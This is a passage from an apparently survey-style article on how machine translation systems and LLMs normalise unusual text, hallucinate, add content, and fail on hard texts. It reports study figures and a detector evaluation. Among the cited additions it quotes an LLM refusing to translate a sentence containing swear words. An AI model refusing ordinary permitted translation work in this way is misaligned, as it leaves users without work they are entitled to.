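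GPT-4's behaviour supports this. When it translated English documents into Chinese, 43 percent of the translations had the same degree of unnatural wording. The share fell to 25 percent when the researchers asked it to polish its own translations, so GPT-4 could write more natural Chinese than it did when asked only to translate.

As a remedy, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 polish the translations in the training data, then fine-tuned a small Llama 3.1 model on the result. For comparison, they trained one version on the original translations and another on new translations by GPT-4. The table gives perplexity on single sentences, where lower means more natural, and the average rank from human judges, where 1 is best and 3 is worst.

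| Training translations | Perplexity, into Chinese | Perplexity, into English | Rank, into Chinese | Rank, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 103.3 | 84.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| New ones by GPT-4 | 104.9 | 88.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Originals polished by GPT-4 | 90.0 | 72.7 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

One improvement involved the German verb "aufwarten mit" ("to offer"), whose parts can separate, leaving "warten" ("to wait") on its own. In a sentence about amplifiers, the model trained on the original data produced "wait with an authenticity", while the one trained on polished data produced "deliver a level of authenticity". A simpler remedy, removing the 20 percent of training examples with the highest perplexity, also made the output more natural and slightly raised its CometKiwi-22 score. Since CometKiwi-22 tends to score literal translations higher, its bias is unlikely to explain the gain.

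The evidence that fine-tuning harms idiom translation in particular is weaker. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) found that fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on translations did not make its idiom translations more literal, and improved them by some measures. *Lost in Literalism* did not measure idioms separately, so its remedy may work mainly on sentence structure and word choice.

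### When the literal meaning is the right one

Strong models can also make the opposite mistake and read a literal phrase as figurative. Almheiri and colleagues tested models on phrases placed in Chinese, Japanese and Russian sentences and dialogues. GPT-5.2 identified the meaning of figurative uses 97 percent of the time, but that of literal uses only 35 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99 and 40 percent. A model that made this mistake in translation would render "kicked the bucket" as "died" even when the sentence was about an actual bucket.

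Some answer options did not quite fit the sentences, particularly in Japanese, which may have lowered the scores. But on a sample of the Russian questions, native speakers got 99 percent right and the best commercial model got 65 percent. The researchers think the models tend to choose the figurative meaning because that is how idioms are usually used in training text.

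## Plausible but unlikely content that is changed into something more common

When a system mistakes a literal phrase for an idiom, it replaces an unusual meaning with a more common one. This normalisation also happens in sentences without idioms. Three examples come from the Last Translation Benchmark, a collection of texts that most leading systems mistranslate (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026).

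"The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record" implies that both nurses are men. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "nurses" into Czech as "sestry", the usual word, which is feminine and can also mean "sisters". They also kept the men's record, so women hold it in all three translations, which makes the sentence as a whole less plausible.

The Italian question "Come si dice formaggio in inglese?" asks for the English word for "formaggio". Most systems translated it as "How do you say cheese in English?", which already contains the answer. A translation normally puts every word into the new language, but here "formaggio" has to stay in Italian.

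In the Czech sentence "Frnk, a byly pryč", the first word imitates a sudden departure, as in "Whoosh, and they were gone". Gemma 4 translated the sentence into Dutch as "Frank, en ze waren weg", turning the sound into a man's name. Most systems made a different mistake and copied "Frnk" unchanged. The translation service Lara correctly used "Zoef", a Dutch sound word.

### Weighing the source against what is common

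A simple calculation illustrates how a common reading can win even when the source points to the unusual one. Take "Der Schüler ließ den Schulleiter nachsitzen" ("The pupil gave the headmaster detention"). Suppose that in 98 of 100 sentences about these two people and a detention, the headmaster gives it. The usual reading then has a prior probability of 0.98, meaning its probability before the system considers this particular source, and the unusual reading has 0.02. Suppose also that the system treats the German wording as 20 times more probable if the pupil gives the detention than if the headmaster does. Bayes' rule combines the two:

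P(unusual | source) = (0.02 × 20) / (0.02 × 20 + 0.98 × 1) = 0.40 / 1.38 ≈ 0.29

The evidence favours the pupil 20 to 1, but the headmaster is still the more probable answer. Stronger evidence reverses the result.

| How strongly the source favours the unusual reading | Probability of the unusual reading |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1 (no evidence either way) | 2% |
| 20 to 1 | 29% |
| 49 to 1 | 50% |
| 200 to 1 | 80% |
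| 2,000 to 1 | 98% |

The evidence is overwhelming to a reader who knows German, because "der" and "den" show who does what to whom. A ratio of only 20 to 1 would mean the system had learned this part of German grammar poorly. The same prior therefore does much more harm in a system that knows the language poorly than in one that knows it well.

The calculation illustrates the trade-off and does not describe how a neural network computes. SMT systems score the match with the source and the naturalness of the output separately, but NMT systems and LLMs do not. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) analyse LLMs in terms of priors and evidence. They do not claim that the models calculate either one, but they argue that a system trained to predict text will behave much as if it did. The prior should not matter if only one answer fits the input, but no model identifies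 perfectly which outputs fit which inputs, so wrong answers keep some probability, and common wrong answers keep the most.

### Scrambled word order

Parthasarathi, Sinha and colleagues (2021), in *Sometimes We Want Ungrammatical Translations*, measured how strongly NMT systems pull unusual input back towards normal language. They changed the word order of English sentences in 16 ways, without adding or removing words, and had four systems translate the results into seven languages. These are four of the changes, applied to "Tom said he couldn't find a decent place to live":

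| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Swap nouns | "Tom said a decent place couldn't find he to live" |
| Swap verbs | "Tom live he find n't said a decent place to could" |
| Shuffle the second half | "Tom said he couldn't find a decent live place to" |
| Reverse everything | "live to place decent a find n't could he said Tom" |

A system can respond by translating the sentence the writer probably started from, which the paper calls robustness, or by carrying the odd order over into the translation, which it calls faithfulness. The two measures are

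robustness = (1/N) × Σ κ(g, t′)

faithfulness = (1/N) × Σ κ(g′, t′)

where the sums run over N sentences. Here t′ is the system's translation of the scrambled sentence, g is the reference translation of the original, g′ is that reference after the same kind of scrambling, and κ is the similarity between two sentences, measured with BLEU.

For example, swapping the nouns in "The dog bit the man" gives "The man bit the dog". The German reference changes from "Der Hund biss den Mann" (g) to "Der Mann biss den Hund" (g′). If the system still says that the dog bit the man, its output matches g perfectly and g′ only partly, so it is robust and unfaithful. In this case it is also wrong, because "The man bit the dog" is a clear sentence with a different meaning.

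Robustness was generally higher than faithfulness across the changes and languages. The systems were most robust when only small grammatical words, such as prepositions and articles, switched places, and they repaired short sentences better than long ones. Full reversal was among the changes they reproduced most faithfully. Parthasarathi and colleagues suspect that short, familiar runs of words were enough to trigger the normal translation, and doubt that the systems worked out what the writer meant.

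Sentences that a system translated well in their original order also tended to have higher robustness, while the link with faithfulness was weaker. Improving scores on ordinary text may therefore also make a system more likely to normalise unusual wording.

The comparison probably exaggerates how unfaithful the systems were. Independent random shuffles of an English sentence and its German translation put the words in unrelated orders, so even a perfect word-for-word translation would share few runs of words with g′. Many of the scrambled sentences also had no clear meaning to preserve. Noun swaps are a better test of unusual but meaningful content, although they often produced nonsense too.

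The paper gives three reasons why a system should not always correct its input. A language learner may want a translation that reveals the mistakes in a sentence. Word order can carry the meaning, as with the man and the dog. A poet may choose an unusual order for its rhythm or rhyme.

### Likely and unlikely answers to the same task

Most sentences have several good translations, which makes it hard to measure how much the probability of an answer affects accuracy. McCoy and colleagues avoided this problem with tasks that have exactly one correct answer. One was decoding rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". The rule is the same whatever the message says, but the researchers predicted that LLMs would decode likely sentences better than unlikely ones. They prepared three sets of 100 sentences:

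| Probability | How the researchers made the sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Taken from an online news service | "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" |
| Medium | Some words replaced with unlikely but grammatical ones | "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" |
| Low | Most of the words of the medium set shuffled | "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" |

GPT-4 was much more accurate when the correct answer was a likely sentence. The figures for moving articles come from the version of the study published the following year.

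| Task | High-probability answer | Low-probability answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Put reversed words back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Turn Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each article with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

The low-probability answers were ungrammatical, so these gaps do not directly measure performance on sentences like the one about the nurses. In a second experiment that comes closer, the researchers changed one word in each likely sentence to a similarly spelled word that was grammatical but odd, encoded the result in rot-13 and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode it. Both models produced the original, common sentence more often than the altered one, which was the correct answer. GPT-4 changed "a bridge of their owl" to "a bridge of their own", names that people "chanted" to names that they "changed", and "a very beige responsibility" to "a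 very big responsibility". A reader who had not decoded the message would not notice any of these errors.

The models relied even more on common text when the cipher was rarer. GPT-4's answers for rot-13 differed from the correct ones by an average of 3.4 single-character edits. For rot-10, which is much less common online, the average was 68.4, and many of the answers were famous lines. GPT-4 decoded a sentence about a professor who founded a university as the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. In the calculation above, the evidence had dropped to nearly 1 to 1, so the answer depended almost entirely on the prior. The medical translation systems that turned film subtitles into sentences about kidneys may have failed in a similar way. If so, normalisation and complete hallucination could be two ends of one scale, based on how much information the system gets from the source.

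But a preference for common sentences does not explain all the errors. When decoding another rare cipher, GPT-4 changed "This decision was influenced by the political climate" into a sentence about a "decryption" and a "programming language", even though "decryption" is a much rarer word than "decision". McCoy and colleagues think the model picked up the subject from the instructions, which mentioned a cipher.

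They also tested whether an unlikely input lowers accuracy as much as an unlikely output. When GPT-4 had to encode sentences into rot-13, its accuracy was 21 percent for likely sentences and 11 percent for unlikely ones, a smaller gap than for decoding. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the published version, covered five LLMs and found that the probability of the input had little or no effect on most tasks. The exception was giving the birthdays of public figures, which a model has to have learned because it can't derive them from a rule. Translation requires both rules and learned facts. No rule gives the English for a rare word like "Küfer" ("cooper"), so a rare input should matter there. In "The pupil gave the headmaster detention", every word is common, and the difficulty is that the correct output is an unlikely sentence.

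Accuracy also depended on how common the task was. GPT-4 sorted lists of words into alphabetical order with 80 percent accuracy, but into reverse alphabetical order with only 32 percent. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse order. For numbers, where web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, accuracy was 82 and 80 percent. This may help explain the result on the "formaggio" question, since translating every word is the usual task and leaving one word in the source language is a rare variant.

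### Reasoning models and exact copying

GPT-4 answered these questions directly. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, generates a chain of reasoning before it answers. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested it on some of the same tasks. On the cipher, o1 got 92 percent right when the answers were most likely and 47 percent when they were least likely. Both figures are far above GPT-4's, but the gap between them is wider, at 45 percentage points compared with 38 for GPT-4. o1 improved more on swapping articles.

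The model also generated more reasoning tokens when the correct answer was unlikely, so those questions were harder for it even when it got them right. It had less trouble with rare tasks than before, and formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9 percent accuracy, almost the same as from the first letters. A difference between common and rare tasks reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by having the model sort words that all began with the same letter.

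McCoy and colleagues suggest two reasons why the effect persists in models that reason before answering. A model writes its reasoning by predicting text, so the reasoning may also drift towards likely wording. If the model considers several answers, it may choose the one that sounds most plausible. A reasoning model translating the headmaster's detention could therefore reject the right answer because a wrong one sounds more plausible, although the study did not test translation.

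Newer models still have trouble reproducing some unusual text, but not always because the text is improbable. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro could copy strings such as long sequences of zeros and ones. All three failed on many strings, and their accuracy on longer ones often fell well below 50 percent. They did worse on more repetitive strings, even though these are easier to predict. Wen and colleagues attribute this to how Transformers represent position. A model seems to find its place in the string by looking for an earlier stretch that matches what it has just written, and in a repetitive string many stretches match. A copying error is therefore evidence of normalisation only if the output is a more common version of the input.

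### Typing errors and intended oddities

Preferring the likely reading is arguably right most of the time, because much odd input comes from mistakes. McCoy and colleagues agree that fixing typing errors is often useful. People also prefer likely readings. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) discusses sentences like "The mother gave the candle the daughter". Most readers would assume that the writer left out "to" and that the daughter got the candle. ChatGPT interpreted such sentences non-literally 92 percent of the time. Like people, it did so less often when the sentence had an extra "to", as in "The mother gave the daughter to the candle", perhaps because writers drop words more often than they add them.

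Whether a correction is right depends on how often people make the mistake and how often they mean the unusual thing. In one of the cipher sentences, GPT-4 changed "we need to collaborate with otters" to "we need to collaborate with others". Suppose that in such sentences people mean "others" 100,000 times as often as "otters", and that when they mean "others" they type "otters" once in 1,000 times. Then "otters" is a typing error 100 times as often as it is intended, and a system should correct it. In a report on river wildlife, people might mean "others" only ten times as often as "otters". Then "otters" is intended 100 times as often as it is a typing error. A system that relies on general frequencies and ignores the rest of the document would make the same correction in the wildlife report, where it would nearly always be wrong.

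The defence works better for some of the 2026 examples than for others. "Frank" is a reasonable guess for "Frnk" if a letter is missing, although it leaves the name with no clear role in the sentence. But the nurses example cannot be explained as a corrected typing error. If the systems had treated the source as an error for "women's world record", they would have changed the record too, and they did not. Nor would any likely slip turn a sensible question about cheese into the one about "formaggio".

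Preferring the likely reading is riskiest in texts meant to contain unlikely things. News reports often cover events because they are unusual, and fiction and jokes depend on surprises. Readers also find a wrong correction harder to notice than a typing error the system kept.

Parthasarathi and colleagues want users to be able to choose how closely a system keeps to unusual input. The obvious way to do this with an LLM is to add an instruction, but a test on a related task suggests that this only partly works. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) examines how vision-language models, which process images as well as text, tend to correct strange words when they transcribe a document. The researchers told two small models to copy everything exactly. The extra errors caused by scrambled words fell from 2.04 to 1.07 percent of words for Qwen3-VL-4B and from 1.48 to 1.04 percent for Qwen3.5-4B. However,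 the instruction also slightly raised the models' error rates on normal text, from 0.29 to 0.66 percent and from 0.25 to 0.34 percent respectively.

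## How large language models fail differently from earlier systems

LLMs make different kinds of errors from the systems they replaced, and software built to catch the old errors can miss the new ones. A system that turns an unlikely sentence into a likelier one is still translating, but LLMs sometimes do something else, such as replying in the wrong language, adding a comment or refusing the task. Even so, LLMs now translate most text better than the earlier systems. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) cites tests on WMT24++, a collection covering 55 languages and dialects, in which the leading LLMs outperformed DeepL and Google Translate in every language pair tested.

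### Hallucination in dedicated multilingual networks

The best counts of hallucinations in the older kind of system come from the M2M-100 family of NMT models. Besides testing these models on misspelled sentences, Guerreiro and colleagues had them translate ordinary Wikipedia sentences between English and 32 other languages. They treated an unusually small contribution from the source, or four-word sequences repeated more often in the output than in the source, as signs of hallucination. The table gives average hallucination rates. SMaLL100 is a small model distilled from the largest M2M model.

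| Model | Little training data | Moderate | Plenty | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M, 418 million parameters | 15.2% | 0.25% | 0.025% | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| M2M, 1.2 billion | 12.5% | 0.11% | 0.010% | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| M2M, 12 billion | 11.2% | 0.03% | 0% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| SMaLL100, 330 million | 2.4% | 0.06% | 0.005% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

The amount of training data affected hallucination rates far more than the size of the model did. Rates also varied widely among languages with little data. For the largest model, half of those translation directions had rates of about 2 percent or less, so a few very bad ones account for most of the 11 percent average. In a separate test without English, the middle-sized M2M model hallucinated in nearly half of its translations from Romanian into Armenian and from Afrikaans into Zulu.

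Most hallucinations were unrelated to the source when there was little data, but were repetitions when there was more. More than one in eight of the Tamil hallucinations contained toxic language, and researchers found toxic outputs word for word in the web text behind the training data.

M2M did not consistently hallucinate more on medical text than on Wikipedia. This differs from the experiments with single-domain systems, probably because M2M's 7.5 billion training pairs covered many subjects. Unfamiliar languages were a much bigger problem for M2M than unfamiliar subjects.

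The counts may be too low. Earlier work validated the first sign on hallucinations that people had marked, but the sign would miss the kind Xu and colleagues described, in which the source contributes as much as usual but in the wrong places.

### Output that is not a translation

These counts exclude the GPT models because measuring the source's contribution requires access to a model's internal numbers. The evidence that GPT models fail differently comes mainly from the misspelled sentences. ChatGPT hallucinated on 0.18 percent of them in languages with a moderate amount of data and 0.06 percent in those with the least, although hallucinations are usually more common in languages with less data. It wrote in the wrong language, added text or failed to translate, in one case writing that there was "no way to translate it to Vietnamese". The NMT models often got stuck repeating characters,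 but ChatGPT never did. Almost all of its hallucinations disappeared when the researchers had it try again, so chance in choosing tokens caused many of them.

An NMT system can only translate. An LLM can do many things with a sentence, so it first has to work out from the prompt that it should translate. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Translation Switch*, looked for this step inside Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's internal numbers as thousands of "features", of which only a few are active at a time. They searched in two stages:

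1. They kept the 1,004 features that were active in at least 60 percent of translation prompts.
2. Of these, they kept the 45 that pushed the model's internal state in nearly the same direction whatever the sentence was.

Switching off such features in one layer raised the hallucination rate in English-to-Chinese translation by 48 percentage points. Strengthening a single feature lowered it.

| From English into | Hallucination rate, normal | With one feature strengthened |
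|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 19% | 10% |
| Russian | 29% | 16% |
| Japanese | 31% | 18% |
| Arabic | 42% | 29% |

The researchers found the feature using only Chinese translations, so it seems to help start the task rather than store knowledge of a language. "Hallucination" here includes empty output, untranslated text and output in the wrong language. The model could apparently translate many of these sentences but did not start translating them. Its hallucination rates are much higher than those of large commercial models, and the features did not carry over to Llama models, so the explanation may not hold for other models.

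### Additions that a human translator might make

Added text is harder to judge, because human translators add words too. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, studied the problem at Language Weaver, a commercial translation provider. Their quality-estimation software had been rating some LLM translations too highly because it missed fluent additions. They distinguish four kinds:

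| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Repeating | The Italian for "wait", dozens of times |
| Detached: almost none of the content is in the source | "I apologize, but I don't feel comfortable translating that particular phrase" |
| Partially detached: a chunk of extra text | "Translation into Italian:" before a correct translation |
| Minimally detached: a word or two | "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" becomes "North Korea's" in Dutch |

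The last kind includes both inventions and useful explanations. Vasileva and Sim approve of an Italian translation that spelled out "NSW" as "New South Wales", and of one that turned "Al's was around the corner" into "Al's shop was around the corner". Translators call this explicitation. Whether it is right depends on the context, since "Al's" could also mean a bar or a flat. Likewise, "North Korea's" would be defensible if the previous sentence had named the country.

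They tested two detectors. One was their quality-estimation model, further trained on artificial examples of added text. The other used software that matches each word of the translation to words in the source, and raised an alarm when two or more words in a row had no match. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of additions that the detector found.

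| Test set | Items with added text | Quality estimation: precision / recall | Word matching: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT translations, mostly refusals and comments | 54 of 4,901 | 0.86 / 0.80 | 0.89 / 1.00 |
| Examples from the company's developers | 239 of 955 | 0.98 / 0.54 | 0.20 / 0.34 |
| Output of automatic post-editing | 22 of 44 | 1.00 / 0.36 | 0.95 / 0.95 |
| Minimal additions | 22 of 197 | 1.00 / 0.18 | 0.22 / 0.77 |

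Word matching found 17 of the 22 minimal additions but also raised 59 false alarms. One it missed was "breathtaking", which a model had added to a description of a sea view. Many false alarms came from ordinary differences between languages, such as an Italian translation that used three words for "get". Only three of the 59 were strictly explicitation, so this test offers little evidence on how often LLMs explain things as a good translator would. The "NSW" and "Al's" examples came from newer models, and the paper does not measure how common such cases are.

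The figures in the last row are also imprecise because they are based on only 22 minimal additions. *HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, 2026) now provides much more data, with 350,959 samples in 38 language pairs, in which professional translators marked the hallucinated stretches of text.

### What a hallucination rate of 33 to 60 percent means

Some news reports give the impression that LLMs hallucinate in a third or more of their translations. For example, *Alibaba Flags Hallucination Risks in Multilingual AI Translation*, an article in the translation trade publication Slator, has a section headed "High Hallucination Rates Across the Board". The figures come from *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Alibaba and Tianjin University that tested 17 LLMs on translation from English into 11 languages. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest rate, 33 percent. Most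 of the others were below 58 percent, and Seed-X-PPO-7B, a small translation model, reached 84 percent.

However, the researchers chose the test sentences because LLMs had failed on them:

1. They took 4.07 million English sentences from WMT data and web text.
2. Four LLMs translated all of them, which gave about 16 million translations.
3. Three other LLMs judged every translation, and those that at least two judges flagged went on to the next step.
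4. Five professional linguists checked the flagged translations and confirmed 5,435 hallucinations.

The 17 models then translated the source texts of those 5,435 hallucinations. GPT-4o-mini's rate of 33 percent therefore means that it failed on a third of the sentences that at least one of four LLMs had already failed on. The confirmed hallucinations amount to about one in 3,000 of the original 16 million translations. The judges probably missed some, so the true rate may be higher. The rate was highest, about 0.24 percent, for texts under 50 characters and lowest for texts of 100 to 499 characters.

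The selection also makes the ranking of models unreliable. The four LLMs that supplied the failures, including GPT-4o-mini, were tested on sentences they had already failed on, while the other 13 were tested only on other models' failures.

The study is more useful for the kinds of failure it documents. About two thirds of the hallucinations from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash were in the wrong language, usually one similar to the right one, such as Spanish instead of Portuguese. Most hallucinations from Alibaba's Qwen3-Max added information. One model, which the paper does not name, translated "So I got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs" into Chinese and added that the speaker bought the box on Tmall, Alibaba's shopping site.

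Some outputs counted as wrong-language errors may be in the right language. In the paper's example, a model asked to translate "Small arms" and two dates into Japanese supposedly wrote Chinese, but the same characters are the normal Japanese translation. Short texts in related languages are often identical, as with "casa grande" ("big house") in Spanish and Portuguese. Such cases may have raised the wrong-language error rate for the shortest texts.

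### Misspelt and informal text

LLMs are clearly better than earlier systems at translating careless online writing. For *RoCS-MT*, Bawden and Sagot (2023) collected 1,922 English sentences from Reddit, chosen for their unusual spelling and style. They wrote a tidied version of each sentence and had professionals translate the tidied versions. They compared how well the systems in the 2023 WMT competition translated the tidied and original sentences. The table gives COMET scores for both.

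| System | Into Czech: tidied / original | Into German: tidied / original |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.857 / 0.825 | 0.869 / 0.837 |
| NLLB, a multilingual NMT model | 0.837 / 0.792 | 0.836 / 0.786 |
| ONLINE-W, an anonymous online system | 0.865 / 0.782 | 0.892 / 0.809 |
| CUNI-DocTransformer, an NMT system | 0.840 / 0.694 | – |

ONLINE-W translated tidied text better than GPT-4, but its quality fell more than twice as much as GPT-4's on the original text. Spellings based on sound ("wot"), missing vowels and shortened words caused the most trouble. Common variants were easier than rare ones; several systems translated "tho", for example, but fewer translated "tmro". Most systems copied "moooorrreeee pollliitte" into the German, while GPT-4 translated both words and stretched one of the German words ("viiiieeeel").

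Bawden and Sagot warn against treating this as proof that GPT-4 generalises better, because its training data may include the test sentences, which were taken from posts made on a public website between 2017 and 2022. The reference translations were new, so GPT-4 could not have memorised them, but if it was trained on many similar posts, the test sentences were not unfamiliar text. This matters for predicting how GPT-4 would handle slang that appears later, though not for someone who just wants a Reddit post translated.

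The same doubt applies to the tests by Guerreiro and colleagues, which used Wikipedia sentences that were public before OpenAI trained its models. They therefore repeated the misspelling test on WMT sentences from 2022, which were newer than the models' training data, and got largely the same results. Contamination is unlikely to explain the low hallucination rates in that test.

Informal text can also cause the failures typical of LLMs. The refusal Vasileva and Sim quote was a response to a sentence with swear words. In an example from the 2025 benchmark, an LLM asked to translate "me: tbh i liked you blah blah blah" into Chinese only tidied the English, returning "Honestly, I liked you. Blah blah blah."

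### Whether reasoning helps

Early evidence suggested that reasoning before translating was useless or slightly harmful. *LLM Reasoning for Machine Translation* (Zebaze, Bawden and Sagot, 2025) tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models on translation from English into ten languages and found little difference with and without reasoning. *Unlocking Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (Rajaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested four other models on nine languages. All four had lower average xCOMET scores with reasoning.

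| Model | With reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 80.1 | 80.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.6 | 79.9 |
| Command A Reasoning | 77.3 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.9 | 78.7 |

The models' reasoning went through a text piece by piece, with little reconsideration. Rajaee and colleagues measured reconsideration by counting the words "Wait" and "Alternatively". Command A Reasoning averaged 1.56 of these words per text, and the other three models averaged about 0.1 or less.

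They then trained Command A Reasoning on 28,000 examples in which the reasoning consisted of a draft, a revision for meaning, a revision for fluency and a final version. Its score rose from 77.3 to 82.0. But training on the same final translations without the reasoning gave 81.5, so most of the gain came from better training translations. Zebaze and colleagues likewise found, with a small Gemma model, that reasoning helped when it contained attempts at the translation, but that improving the training translations helped more.

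The scoring may have put reasoning at a disadvantage. Rajaee and colleagues used xCOMET-XL, one of the metrics that usually scored literal translations of idioms above idiomatic ones, so the score could have fallen if reasoning led a model to a more idiomatic translation. This cannot be the whole explanation, since Zebaze and colleagues used other metrics and also found no real gain from reasoning.

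More recent results favour reasoning. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), reasoning improved MetricX-24 scores by 0.26 points for Gemma 4 31B and 0.39 for Qwen3-32B, on a 25-point scale. These gains are small but statistically clear, and Qwen3-32B had not benefited from reasoning in the 2025 tests. *M-GATE* compares 27 reasoning configurations with the same models without reasoning, on hard translations. All 27 did better, by an average of 0.05 on the benchmark's normalised scale.

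The difficulty of the text may explain part of the disagreement. When Rajaee and colleagues had a strong translation model revise its drafts in several steps, fewer than 10 percent of the documents improved substantially, because the first draft was usually good already. Reasoning therefore has little to improve on ordinary text, and it can introduce mistakes. *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?* (2026) describes cases in which an error in the reasoning ended up in the translation. In tests reported in *PluraMath* (2026), small models also very often reached their limit on reasoning tokens before they had finished reasoning about a translation.

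### Languages with little text

The gap between languages remains large for LLMs. Zebaze and colleagues report these scores for three sizes of Qwen3 without reasoning. The first number is BLEU, and the second is MetricX, which runs from 0 (best) to 25 (worst).

| Parameters | Into French | Into Lithuanian | Into Kazakh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 23.3 / 8.5 | 1.8 / 23.8 | 0.5 / 22.3 |
| 4 billion | 44.7 / 3.1 | 13.1 / 15.5 | 8.2 / 16.4 |
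| 32 billion | 50.9 / 2.0 | 24.1 / 7.6 | 18.1 / 8.4 |

BLEU scores are not strictly comparable between languages, but MetricX scores show the same pattern. The smallest model's Kazakh translations score close to the worst possible, while its French translations are at least partly usable. Larger models narrow the gap but do not close it. A low score does not distinguish clumsy output from output unrelated to the source, but the small model's frequent hallucinations in the Moroccan Darija study suggest that much of its low-scoring output can be unrelated.

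The figure of one hallucination in 3,000 translations covers only 11 languages with plenty of text. No equally large count exists for LLMs translating into languages such as Tamil or Zulu, where M2M did worst.

In 2023, a dedicated translation system could still be a better choice than a large language model for some languages. When an M2M model hallucinated, Guerreiro and colleagues passed the sentence to another system. Other M2M models often failed too, especially when the first output had been unrelated to the source, probably because the models shared training data. ChatGPT and GPT-4 did better, but NLLB, a dedicated translation system, generally did best for languages with little or moderate data.

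## Whether rare words and complex syntax predict translation failure

Rare words and complicated sentences are poor predictors of which texts current systems translate badly. "City get a nice easy draw at home" contains only common words and a single clause, but Sentinel-src, a neural network trained to predict translation difficulty, ranked it among the hardest English texts from the 2024 WMT competition. A translator probably has to know that City is a football club and that "draw" refers to its next opponent, not a tied match.

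### Predicting difficulty from the source text

Proietti, Perrella and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty*, compared several ways of predicting difficulty. They defined it by results. If people give a system's German translation of one text 60 points out of 100 and its translation of another text 90, the text with 60 points is harder for that system in German. A predictor has to put texts in the right order without access to those translations. These were the main candidates:

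- **Text length** is the number of tokens.
- **Word rarity** is the average frequency of the text's words in a large reference collection, with the sign reversed.
- **Syntactic complexity** is the height of the dependency tree, a diagram that attaches each word to the word it depends on. In "She limped home", the other two words attach directly to "limped", so the height is one step. In "The dentist our goalkeeper's landlord recommended has retired", five steps lead from "our" to "retired".
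- **LLM judgement** is a rating from 0 to 120 of how proficient a translator would need to be.
- **Sentinel-src** reads only the source text. Each of its training examples pairs a text with the score a person gave to one translation of it, and the network learns to predict that score. The 2024 version learned from competitions up to 2023.
- **An artificial crowd** consists of four other systems that translate the text. Quality-estimation software scores their translations, and the average is the prediction.

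The researchers compared each predicted order with the order of the human scores, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for random guesses. They calculated τ separately for each system and target language and then averaged:

DEC = (1/L) × Σ over languages [ (1/M) × Σ over systems τ(predicted, actual) ]

DEC stands for difficulty estimation correlation, L is the number of languages, and M is the number of systems for a language. The table gives the results on the 2024 test sets, with human scores from the two annotation methods, ESA and MQM.

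| Predictor | DEC with ESA | DEC with MQM |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-src-24 | 0.182 | 0.246 |
| Artificial crowd, scored by xCOMET | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Text length | 0.121 | 0.222 |
| Syntactic complexity | 0.080 | 0.170 |
| GPT-4o, told the target language | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| Word rarity | −0.040 | −0.052 |
| Random guessing | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Each text's actual average score | 0.224 | 0.404 |

None of these numbers is high. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.182 means that Sentinel-src ordered 59 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 56 percent for text length and 54 percent for syntactic complexity. The last row, which uses the actual averages, is a ceiling for predictors that give each text a single score. Those averages order only 61 percent of pairs correctly under ESA, partly because different systems fail on different texts.

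Under MQM, length was almost as good a predictor as Sentinel-src, probably because MQM counts errors and longer texts have room for more of them. Length may also explain much of the result for syntactic complexity, since longer sentences tend to have taller syntax trees. When Proietti and colleagues used the predictors to pick a hard subset of the 2024 texts, the subsets chosen by length or by an LLM had average scores close to those of random subsets, while Sentinel-src chose clearly harder texts.

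A single rare word barely changes this measure of word rarity, so the result does not show that rare words are harmless. Suppose "she" makes up 0.4 percent of English text, "home" 0.05 percent and "limped" 0.0001 percent. The average for "She limped home" is 0.15003 percent. Replacing "limped" with "hirpled", whose frequency is close to zero, lowers the average only to 0.15 percent. The geometric mean that Lu and colleagues used is much more sensitive. If "hirpled" is 1,000 times as rare as "limped", the same replacement cuts the sentence's geometric mean to a tenth. With that measure, Lu and colleagues found that common wording gave better translations. Proietti and colleagues also cite a 2021 study in which infrequent words and names were among the hardest to translate.

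A feature can also cause failures without being a useful predictor. The experiments on new structures showed that relative clauses can cause small translation systems to fail. But if current systems translate most relative clauses well and fail mainly for other reasons, a tall syntax tree is of little use in predicting whether a particular text will be mistranslated.

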